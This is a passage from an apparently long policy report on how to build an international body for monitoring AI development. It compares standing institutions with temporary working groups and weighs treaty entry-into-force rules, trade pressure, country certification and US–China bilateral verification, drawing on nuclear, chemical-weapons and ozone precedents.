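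Permanent staff can also become more independent of governments, but this independence has limits. The UN cyber experts were mostly diplomats and officials chosen by their own governments. The OPCW's first head, José Bustani, had a fixed term and an international staff, yet in April 2002, at the urging of the United States, members voted 48 to 7, with 43 abstentions, to dismiss him. An international tribunal ruled the next year that the dismissal was unlawful and awarded him compensation, but he did not get his job back. A member of a temporary group would probably not have such a remedy.

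Working groups cost less than standing institutions, but more than their budgets show, because governments pay their own delegates. If all 128 parties to the conventional weapons treaty sent two people to the 15 days of talks that Schialer proposed, attendance would take 3,840 working days a year, about the same as 17 full-time staff, excluding preparation time and airfare. A standing inspectorate still costs far more, and it has to pay salaries even when members withhold their contributions. The Toda Peace Institute's *From reform to reinvention* (2026) puts American arrears to the UN in the billions of dollars.

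Whether a standing institution handles secrecy better depends on what the members want to keep secret. The cyber expert groups could negotiate in private, which probably made concessions easier but also excluded more than 160 countries. A temporary group is poorly suited to storing a company's test results or a model's design, because somebody has to control access to the files after it disbands. A permanent organisation can at least keep the same security staff and continue to enforce its confidentiality rules.

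Working groups are much easier to close than standing institutions. The group negotiating a biological weapons protocol stopped meeting once members no longer agreed on its work. Closing the UN's commission for inspecting Iraq required a Security Council resolution, which passed in June 2007, more than four years after the inspectors had left the country. By then Iraq had a different government, and other investigators had concluded that the weapons stockpiles did not exist.

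### How many standing bodies are still alive?

A permanent organisation can keep an office open without doing much. In *Life, Death, or Zombie?*, Gray (2018) measured how common this was between 1948 and 2013 among 70 international economic organisations that aimed to promote free trade among their members.

For each organisation in each year, Gray tested whether it was active, according to a standard yearbook of international organisations, and whether its members traded at least as much with one another as a gravity model predicted. The model estimates trade between two countries mainly from the size of their economies and the distance between them, with adjustments for a shared border, language or colonial history.

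Suppose the model predicted that an organisation's members would trade $10 billion with each other. If they traded $11 billion and the organisation was active, Gray would count it as alive that year. If they traded $8 billion, it would be a "zombie". If the yearbook listed it as inactive or left it out, it would be dead regardless of how much its members traded. On this measure, about 52% were alive, nearly 38% were zombies and about 10% were dead.

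The trade test is rough because a war or a bad harvest can reduce trade without any failure by a secretariat, and members may trade heavily for reasons unrelated to the organisation. It also ignores success in other fields. The West African organisation ECOWAS, for example, achieved little in trade but became an important peacekeeper. For an AI monitor, an equivalent test might be the share of declarations it had checked, or how often governments acted on its findings.

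Gray attributes the differences to staffing. Organisations did better when they could attract good people and let them carry out policy without constant interference. The Caribbean Community put its secretariat in Guyana when the country was relatively prosperous, then struggled to recruit as crime and poverty there grew worse. Alternatively, governments may give weak organisations unattractive offices because they never expected much from them. Gray doubts that states would rent a building and hire staff for a body they expected to fail. That is persuasive for most cases, though governments sometimes create organisations mainly to be seen doing something.

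A dormant body may also be worth keeping. In *Operationalizing Institutional Vitality* (2026), Gray replaces the three categories with four (life, stagnation, change and decline) and judges an organisation by comparing its meetings and output with those in its past. Continued meetings can preserve a dormant body's legal authority and experience until members want to use them again. For example, the body that administered American aid to Europe after the Second World War later became the OECD.

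Eilstrup-Sangiovanni's *Death of international organizations* found that more than a third of the intergovernmental organisations created since 1815 had died. The same scholar's *What Kills International Organizations?* identified external shocks as a leading cause. A member's withdrawal is less often fatal. Borzyskowski and Vabulas's *When is Withdrawal from International Organizations Deadly?* found that some withdrawals speed up an organisation's death, but that the exit of a region's dominant power can also prompt reform.

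None of these studies counts working groups in the same way, so they don't show which form is more likely to succeed. They suggest that founders should worry as much about an institution's staff and budget in its tenth year as about its founding.

### One central body or several?

Peter Cihon, Matthijs Maas and Luke Kemp examined this choice in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (2020). A central body can have more political weight, avoid duplicated work and save small countries from sending diplomats to a dozen forums. It also makes forum shopping harder, which is when governments take an issue to whichever body is likely to favour them. The United States and other rich countries did this in the 1980s when they moved talks on stronger intellectual property rules from the UN's specialist agency to trade negotiations, where they had more leverage.

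The case against a central body is that it can be slow to create and hard to correct. Strict duties may also keep important states from joining, while duties that every state accepts may achieve little. Cihon and his co-authors thought that a well-designed central body would be better than fragmentation, but that locking in a bad design could be worse.

In *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Emma Klein and Stewart Patrick of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, argue that several overlapping institutions are more realistic than a single one, because the subject is too broad and governments' interests too different for one organisation to cover it all. Scientific assessment, technical standards, military uses and help for poorer countries need different members and skills. Some duplication also protects against the loss of any one body,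 as the eleven-country team that replaced the UN's North Korea monitors showed.

This disagreement is part of a wider one. In *The Institutional Dynamics of Global Governance in Hard Times*, Faude and Karlsrud (2025) ask whether the shift from formal organisations to a more varied mix is a useful adaptation or a step back towards great-power politics. Examples from AI governance could support either view. The institutes' network has produced practical guidance without waiting for a treaty. But the UN panel, the Council of Europe's convention and China's WAICO have different members and tasks, and none of them checks anything inside a data centre.

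The answer should depend on what is being monitored. If a company moves 10,000 chips between two countries that report to different registries, the chips might be counted twice, or missed because staff at each registry assume the other has recorded them. A single registry would avoid this. Scientific assessment gains more from competition, since two panels that independently reach the same conclusion are more convincing than one, and a disagreement between them shows governments where the evidence is weak.

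### Mixed designs

Governments can use more than one form. The ozone treaties began in 1985 with a framework convention that contained few firm duties, and the Montreal Protocol added limits on specific chemicals two years later. Its members can tighten those limits without a new round of ratifications. They first seek consensus, and if that fails, two thirds of them can decide, as long as that includes majorities of both developed and developing countries. The change then binds every member. To add a new chemical, members must ratify an amendment.

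An AI treaty could use the same division. Members could vote to lower a computing threshold as algorithms improved, but would have to ratify any new power to enter buildings. The risk is that members agree on a framework and then stop. The UN climate convention dates from 1992, and its first protocol with binding targets took effect only in 2005. The conventional weapons treaty is also a framework with protocols. Its members banned blinding laser weapons in 1995, but the consensus rule has held up a protocol on autonomous weapons.

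A permanent secretariat can also bring in temporary experts. The OPCW's Scientific Advisory Board sets up working groups for limited periods, including one in 2018 on how investigators should collect and handle evidence. After a group disbands, the organisation still has its report and the staff who have to apply it. This arrangement would suit an AI monitor particularly well, because a specialist in today's training methods may know little about the methods developers will use in five years. The permanent staff would still need enough technical knowledge to judge the experts' advice.

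Finally, founders can decide in advance how a body will end. The European Coal and Steel Community's fifty-year treaty expired on schedule in 2002, by which time other European institutions were ready to take over its work. Fifty years would be far too long for a first attempt at monitoring AI. A review after three or five years would let members correct mistakes early.

The voting rule at that review matters more than its date. If a body expires unless every member agrees to renew it, a government that dislikes its findings can end it by refusing, as Russia did with the North Korea panel. Founders could instead let the monitor continue unless two thirds of members vote to close it, and require members to decide at the same time who will keep its files.

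## What if leading AI states stay outside?

A monitor could do useful work without the United States and China, but it could not check the training runs that matter most, because its inspectors would have no right to enter data centres in countries that had not joined. In autumn 2026 the American government rejected any new global structure for governing AI, and China supported a UN role without offering to admit inspectors. The monitor's founders can wait for both countries, put pressure on them through trade, or start without them, as the commission that monitors nuclear tests did.

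### What the leading states and companies want

On 23 September 2026, the UN Security Council discussed AI and international security at a meeting France called. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic asked governments for common rules. According to ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026), Altman wanted international standards, fast and accurate incident reporting, and secure channels for sharing news of incidents. These proposals were more modest than the inspection agency he and two colleagues proposed in 2023.

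Amodei's plan focused more on verification. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) describes it as starting with small agreements that everyone could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. Governments would then build systems to verify one another's commitments, followed by a global alert system.

Other companies disagree. Clément Delangue of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, told the Council that the bigger danger was a few companies and countries controlling AI. The heads of Nvidia and Meta oppose slowing down, according to AFP's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026). Roytburg points out that well-funded companies can most easily meet the testing rules that OpenAI and Anthropic want. The Chinese developers DeepSeek and Moonshot were invited to make statements, but Xinhua's account of the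 meeting mentions neither.

The day before the meeting, President Trump told the General Assembly that proposals for international oversight of AI were a "globalist scheme" (Roytburg, 2026, *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'*). His science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the Council that worries about control were no reason to constrain AI with a "new global governance structure" (Borenstein and Peltz, 2026, *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council that it could be*). But in the same week, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the United States had proposed that it and China notify each other of AI incidents affecting national security. The United States therefore objects to a global body, but not to every exchange of information with a rival.

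Xinhua reported that China's ambassador, Fu Cong, called the UN the main channel for governing AI, criticised exclusive "small circles" in technology and invited more countries to join WAICO. Fu also wanted better regulation and cross-border emergency cooperation, which could include some reporting, but Xinhua did not report any mention of inspections.

Basu (2026), in *China's Pivot on Global AI*, expects China to promote its state-centred approach through the UN as well as WAICO. The United States, meanwhile, uses its AI diplomacy largely to counter Chinese influence in international bodies. If one country supports a monitoring body, the other may therefore have a reason to stay out.

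Russia's deputy ambassador, Alexander Repkin, said that states should decide at national level how to keep AI under human control. RAPSI's *Запад принял узкокорыстный подход к ИИ в ущерб инклюзивности* (2026) reports that he wanted any international dialogue to take place between states and by consensus, and thought Western countries had too much weight in the Security Council. Russia does use the UN for general principles. Kommersant's *Зампостпреда при ООН* (2026) reports that a General Assembly committee passed Russia's own resolution on AI governance in November by 79 votes to 57, with 42 abstentions, and that the full Assembly was due to consider it in December.

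Vadim Kozyulin, a scholar at the Russian foreign ministry's Diplomatic Academy, thinks an IAEA for AI is unlikely. In Lenta.ru's *Возможность создания аналога МАГАТЭ в сфере ИИ оценили* (2026), Kozyulin calls it practically impossible to verify a comprehensive ban, because advanced work is secret, users are numerous and the technology spreads quickly into other systems. This is one expert's opinion, not official policy. The argument is good against trying to police every use of AI, but weaker against counting chips in large data centres.

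European governments are the most favourable to international rules on AI. Before the Assembly met, leaders of more than 20 mostly European countries called for binding safety measures, without American or Chinese support. French foreign minister Jean-Noël Barrot asked the Council for common rules within the UN and stronger safeguards. Britain wants to use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a single set of global standards. The EU as a whole has gone furthest in its own law and in the Council of Europe's convention, but neither provides for international inspectors.

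Ivonne A-Baki, an Ecuadorian and Lebanese diplomat whom Tonga nominated for UN Secretary-General, called for AI to be regulated like nuclear weapons, according to AFP's *Candidate for UN chief calls for AI regulation akin to nuclear weapons* (2026). She also wanted the United States and China to reach an agreement on AI, according to Lrytas' *Kandidatė į JT vadoves* (2026). In November the outgoing Secretary-General, António Guterres, asked states to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight. The next day he told the Security Council that the framework should include common ways to evaluate and verify risks, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). AFP wrote that international regulation looked like "little more than a pipe dream" while the two leading powers were competing.

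### The United States is leaving other bodies

On 7 January 2026 Trump ordered the United States to withdraw from 66 international organisations and UN bodies, including the UN's climate panel, the usual model for a scientific panel on AI. The list also included the Freedom Online Coalition, which promotes human rights online, and the Global Forum on Cyber Expertise, which helps countries build their cyber defences. The United States left the World Health Organization later that month and is due to leave UNESCO at the end of December.

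These withdrawals make it less likely that the United States would join an AI organisation soon. But it has not rejected all inspection, since it remains in the IAEA and the OPCW, whose inspectors help it learn about other countries' weapons.

Founders should also plan for members leaving. If a monitor cost $50 million a year and the United States paid 22%, its maximum share of the UN's regular budget, an American exit would cost the monitor $11 million a year. Other members could probably make up the money, but they could not restore the monitor's right to inspect most of the leading laboratories.

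### How many states must join first?

Every treaty needs a rule for when it enters into force. Negotiators can require ratification by a certain number of states, by named states, or by states that account for a large share of the regulated activity.

| Treaty | Who had to ratify | Time from signature to entry into force |
|---|---|---|
| IAEA Statute | 18 states, including three of five named powers | Nine months |
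| Montreal Protocol | 11 states with two thirds of world consumption of the chemicals | 15 months |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | The United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and 40 others | 20 months |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Any 65 states | Four years and three months |
| Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty | 44 named states | Not in force after 30 years |

A treaty that needs only a few states to join before it takes effect, such as WAICO's three, lets a body start quickly, but its first members may have to accept limits that their strongest competitors avoid. Requiring named important states to join first prevents this, but it lets any one of them block the treaty. It can also cause offence, as it did when India objected to being listed among the 44 states that must ratify the test-ban treaty. India has never signed it.

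An entry-into-force rule based on shares can give a state a veto without naming it. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change could take effect only if it was ratified by industrialised countries with at least 55% of that group's 1990 emissions. The United States, with 36%, rejected it in 2001. Without Russia's 17%, the remaining countries could reach only 47%, so the treaty had to wait for Russia, which ratified it in 2004.

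Suppose the United States had 70% of the world's advanced AI chips, China 15% and everyone else 15%. If a treaty took effect only once states with half the chips had joined, the United States could block it alone. If the threshold were 90%, either the United States or China could block it. The treaty could take effect without the United States only if the threshold were 30% or lower.

An AI treaty would work better with two thresholds for taking effect. The monitoring body could hire staff and begin reporting after ten ratifications, but limits on training would take effect only once states with, say, 90% of the chips had joined. Otherwise the limits might only push training into countries outside the treaty.

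### A monitoring network without a treaty in force

The 44 states listed in the test-ban treaty are those that took part in the final negotiations and had nuclear reactors. The treaty lacks ratifications from nine of them. China, Egypt, Iran, Israel and the United States have signed but not ratified, Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023, and India, North Korea and Pakistan have not signed.

The treaty exists because governments bypassed a veto. The negotiations required consensus, which allowed one state to block the text. The Lowy Institute's *AI needs trust* recounts that Australia then took it to the General Assembly, which adopted it in September 1996.

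That November, the states that had signed the treaty adopted a resolution creating a Preparatory Commission with standing as an international organisation and the power to make agreements. The resolution did not depend on the treaty entering into force, so the commission could open an office in Vienna, hire staff and collect contributions. It arranges each monitoring station with the host country's government. Its legal basis is therefore the consent of the states that fund it and host its stations. The United States and China both host stations.

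The commission operates about 300 of its 337 planned facilities. They detect vibrations in the ground, low-frequency sound in the oceans and the air, and radioactive particles and gases. The network detected all six nuclear tests that North Korea carried out between 2006 and 2017. The first was under one kiloton, yet more than 20 seismic stations recorded it, and a station in northern Canada picked up radioactive xenon about two weeks later. The network also tracked fallout from the Fukushima accident in 2011.

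But the commission cannot send inspectors to a suspected test site until the treaty enters into force. In February 2026 the United States accused China of secretly carrying out a nuclear test in June 2020. The commission replied that it had detected no event consistent with a nuclear test, although its network could miss a very small one. An on-site inspection might have helped settle the dispute.

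The founders of an AI monitor could copy the legal arrangement used for the nuclear test-ban treaty and set up a preparatory commission on the day they signed their own treaty, but they would find it harder to monitor states that stayed outside. Other countries could detect North Korea's nuclear tests, even though it never agreed to monitoring, because the vibrations crossed its borders. AI training sends out no comparable signal. Satellites can photograph a new data centre and its cooling equipment, but they cannot show what its chips are doing.

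### Can trade bring outsiders in?

The Montreal Protocol is the most successful precedent. Its members had to stop importing CFCs from non-members from 1990 and stop exporting CFCs to them from 1993. They later restricted imports of products containing CFCs, such as refrigerators. A non-member could avoid these limits by showing that it followed the same rules as members. South Korea, which exported refrigerators and cars, joined in 1992, and the trade limits seem to have been an important reason. Every UN member eventually joined.

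A country that imports its AI chips would be vulnerable to similar limits. A country that makes its own chips and models would mainly lose customers. Suppose its companies earned $40 billion a year from customers in member countries, and those customers would lose $100 billion by switching to worse models. The limits would then hurt the members more than the outsider, and everyone would know it. Refrigerator makers had an easier choice because substitutes for CFCs were becoming available.

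Neither the United States nor China is fully self-sufficient in AI chips. American companies design the leading chips, but a Taiwanese manufacturer makes most of them, using Dutch machines and often South Korean memory. These suppliers could put real pressure on the United States if they acted together, but their governments depend on American military protection, so it is hard to imagine them trying. American export controls have already restricted China's supplies, and China has responded by making more of its own chips.

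Founders could instead reserve benefits for members. The Non-Proliferation Treaty promised countries help with peaceful nuclear technology if they gave up nuclear weapons. An AI monitor could offer its members computing power, technical training and early warnings about dangerous incidents. This would appeal to many poorer countries, provided it did not look like a way to keep technology from everyone else. Pakistan warned at the Security Council meeting that safety measures "must not become instruments of denial of technology".

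Reliable information about each other is the one thing a monitoring body could offer the United States and China that they cannot easily produce themselves. But it could provide this only if both joined, so the offer would do little to persuade the first to join. Access to computing power would not persuade either country.

### Certifying countries instead of companies

Robert Trager and colleagues developed the most detailed plan for using market access in *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023). It borrows from aviation and from the FATF's work on money laundering. It would work as follows:

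1. States create an international AI organisation and agree on minimum standards for regulating civilian AI.
2. Each government writes the standards into its own law and supervises its own companies.
3. The organisation examines whether the government's rules and enforcement meet the standards, and certifies the country if they do.
4. Members ban imports of goods that use AI from uncertified countries anywhere in their supply chains.
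5. Members also stop exporting specialised chips and other important AI inputs to those countries.
6. A country without a certificate can correct the problems and ask for another review.

Members would enforce the rules at their own borders, which would avoid the Security Council's veto. The organisation would not have to license or inspect hundreds of individual companies.

The plan would work best against a country that wanted to attract AI developers by offering weak regulation. If it imported 100,000 chips a year, losing its certificate could stop it from building its next data centre. An outsider that made its own chips would face only the import ban, which is much harder to enforce. A customs officer can find CFCs in a refrigerator, but cannot tell whether an engineer used an uncertified model to design the refrigerator's motor. The Montreal Protocol's members considered banning goods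 that were made with CFCs but did not contain them, and decided in 1993 that this was not feasible.

Members could start by regulating AI services sold directly to their citizens, because regulators can identify the seller. The rules would cover American and Chinese companies that wanted European customers, even if their governments never joined. They would not cover a model that a company or an army used only in its own country. Member governments would have to defend any ban under world trade rules, which generally forbid discrimination between countries but allow exceptions for purposes such as health and security.

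### An agreement between two countries

The United States and China could also verify each other's commitments without creating an organisation, as the United States and the Soviet Union did for nuclear weapons. The 1972 US-Soviet agreements relied on each country's own satellites and prohibited interference with them, and a joint commission discussed complaints. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, each country also sent inspectors to the other's bases and kept a permanent team outside one of the other's missile factories.

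New START, which took effect between the United States and Russia in 2011, allowed each country 18 inspections a year. The two countries exchanged data twice a year and sent each other thousands of notifications about the movement and status of their weapons. They had carried out 328 inspections by March 2020, when the pandemic interrupted the inspections.

These inspectors worked for their own governments, and the treaty gave them immunities directly. The two states held all the rights and duties themselves, so they didn't need to create a new legal person. An AI agreement could use the same arrangement to allow meter readings and chip counts. It would need only two signatures and cover most of the leading developers.

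Bessent's proposed notification system could be a first step, as the hotline between Washington and Moscow was in 1963. But the first limits on nuclear weapons came nine years later, and on-site inspections under a missile treaty began only in 1988. AI developers release new models every few months, so progress at a similar pace would be of little use.

A bilateral agreement can also end quickly. Russia suspended its participation in New START in 2023, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026 without a replacement. No independent staff remained to continue the inspections. Other countries had depended on whatever the two governments chose to publish, which would be a serious drawback for AI, whose accidents could affect people everywhere. Unequal positions would also make an AI agreement harder to reach. The nuclear treaties set similar limits for two countries with similar arsenals, but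 China would have little reason to accept a freeze that preserved an American lead in chips.

An international body could still contribute to a bilateral agreement by developing verification methods that both countries trust. From 1996 to 2002, the United States, Russia and the IAEA worked on ways to check material from dismantled nuclear weapons without revealing the weapons' designs. They never put these methods into use, but AI inspectors would face much the same problem, because they would need to check models without revealing the weights.

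### Is a monitor without the leading states worthless?

Critics can argue that a monitoring body without the leading AI states would inspect everyone except those who create the danger. If its members had only 15% of the world's advanced chips, it would miss the other 85%. It might also create a false sense of security, or burden small developers while the largest ones continued as before.

The standard reply is that monitoring methods and trained staff take years to develop, so work should start before the leading states agree. The history of the nuclear test ban supports this. An international group of scientists began working on seismic monitoring in 1976, twenty years before the treaty, and ran several worldwide trials. By the time governments wanted a treaty, they already had a good idea of what a network could detect.

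The Lowy Institute's article argues that countries without leading AI laboratories are well placed to monitor AI, because they have no laboratory of their own to favour and less use for a rival's secrets. It proposes Australia, which hosts 21 of the test-ban network's facilities and has 160 data centres, with 90 more in development. Researchers there could test whether electricity use reveals AI training. The article acknowledges that China would not see an American ally as neutral, so a monitor would also need staff from other countries.

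A monitor could also reach some American and Chinese companies through its member states. If an American company owned a data centre in a member state, that state could admit inspectors under its own law. Members could also require any developer that sold a model to their citizens to send test results to the monitor. A company might withdraw the model or move the data centre, but members with large markets would have some leverage.

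The nuclear precedent is only partly encouraging. The IAEA's inspections were valuable even while France and China stayed outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which they did until 1992, but the inspections mainly served to stop other countries from building weapons. An AI monitor's most important task would be to watch the countries that are already ahead. Its staff would also lose touch with the technology if they never saw the most advanced chips and models.

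The reply is therefore a stronger argument for a small technical organisation than for a full inspectorate. Fifty specialists could test meters, practise inspections in willing countries and write procedures for a few million dollars a year. If an accident persuaded the United States and China to accept inspections, the inspections might then begin within months instead of years. Until then, every report from the organisation should state prominently what share of the world's computing power its inspectors can reach.
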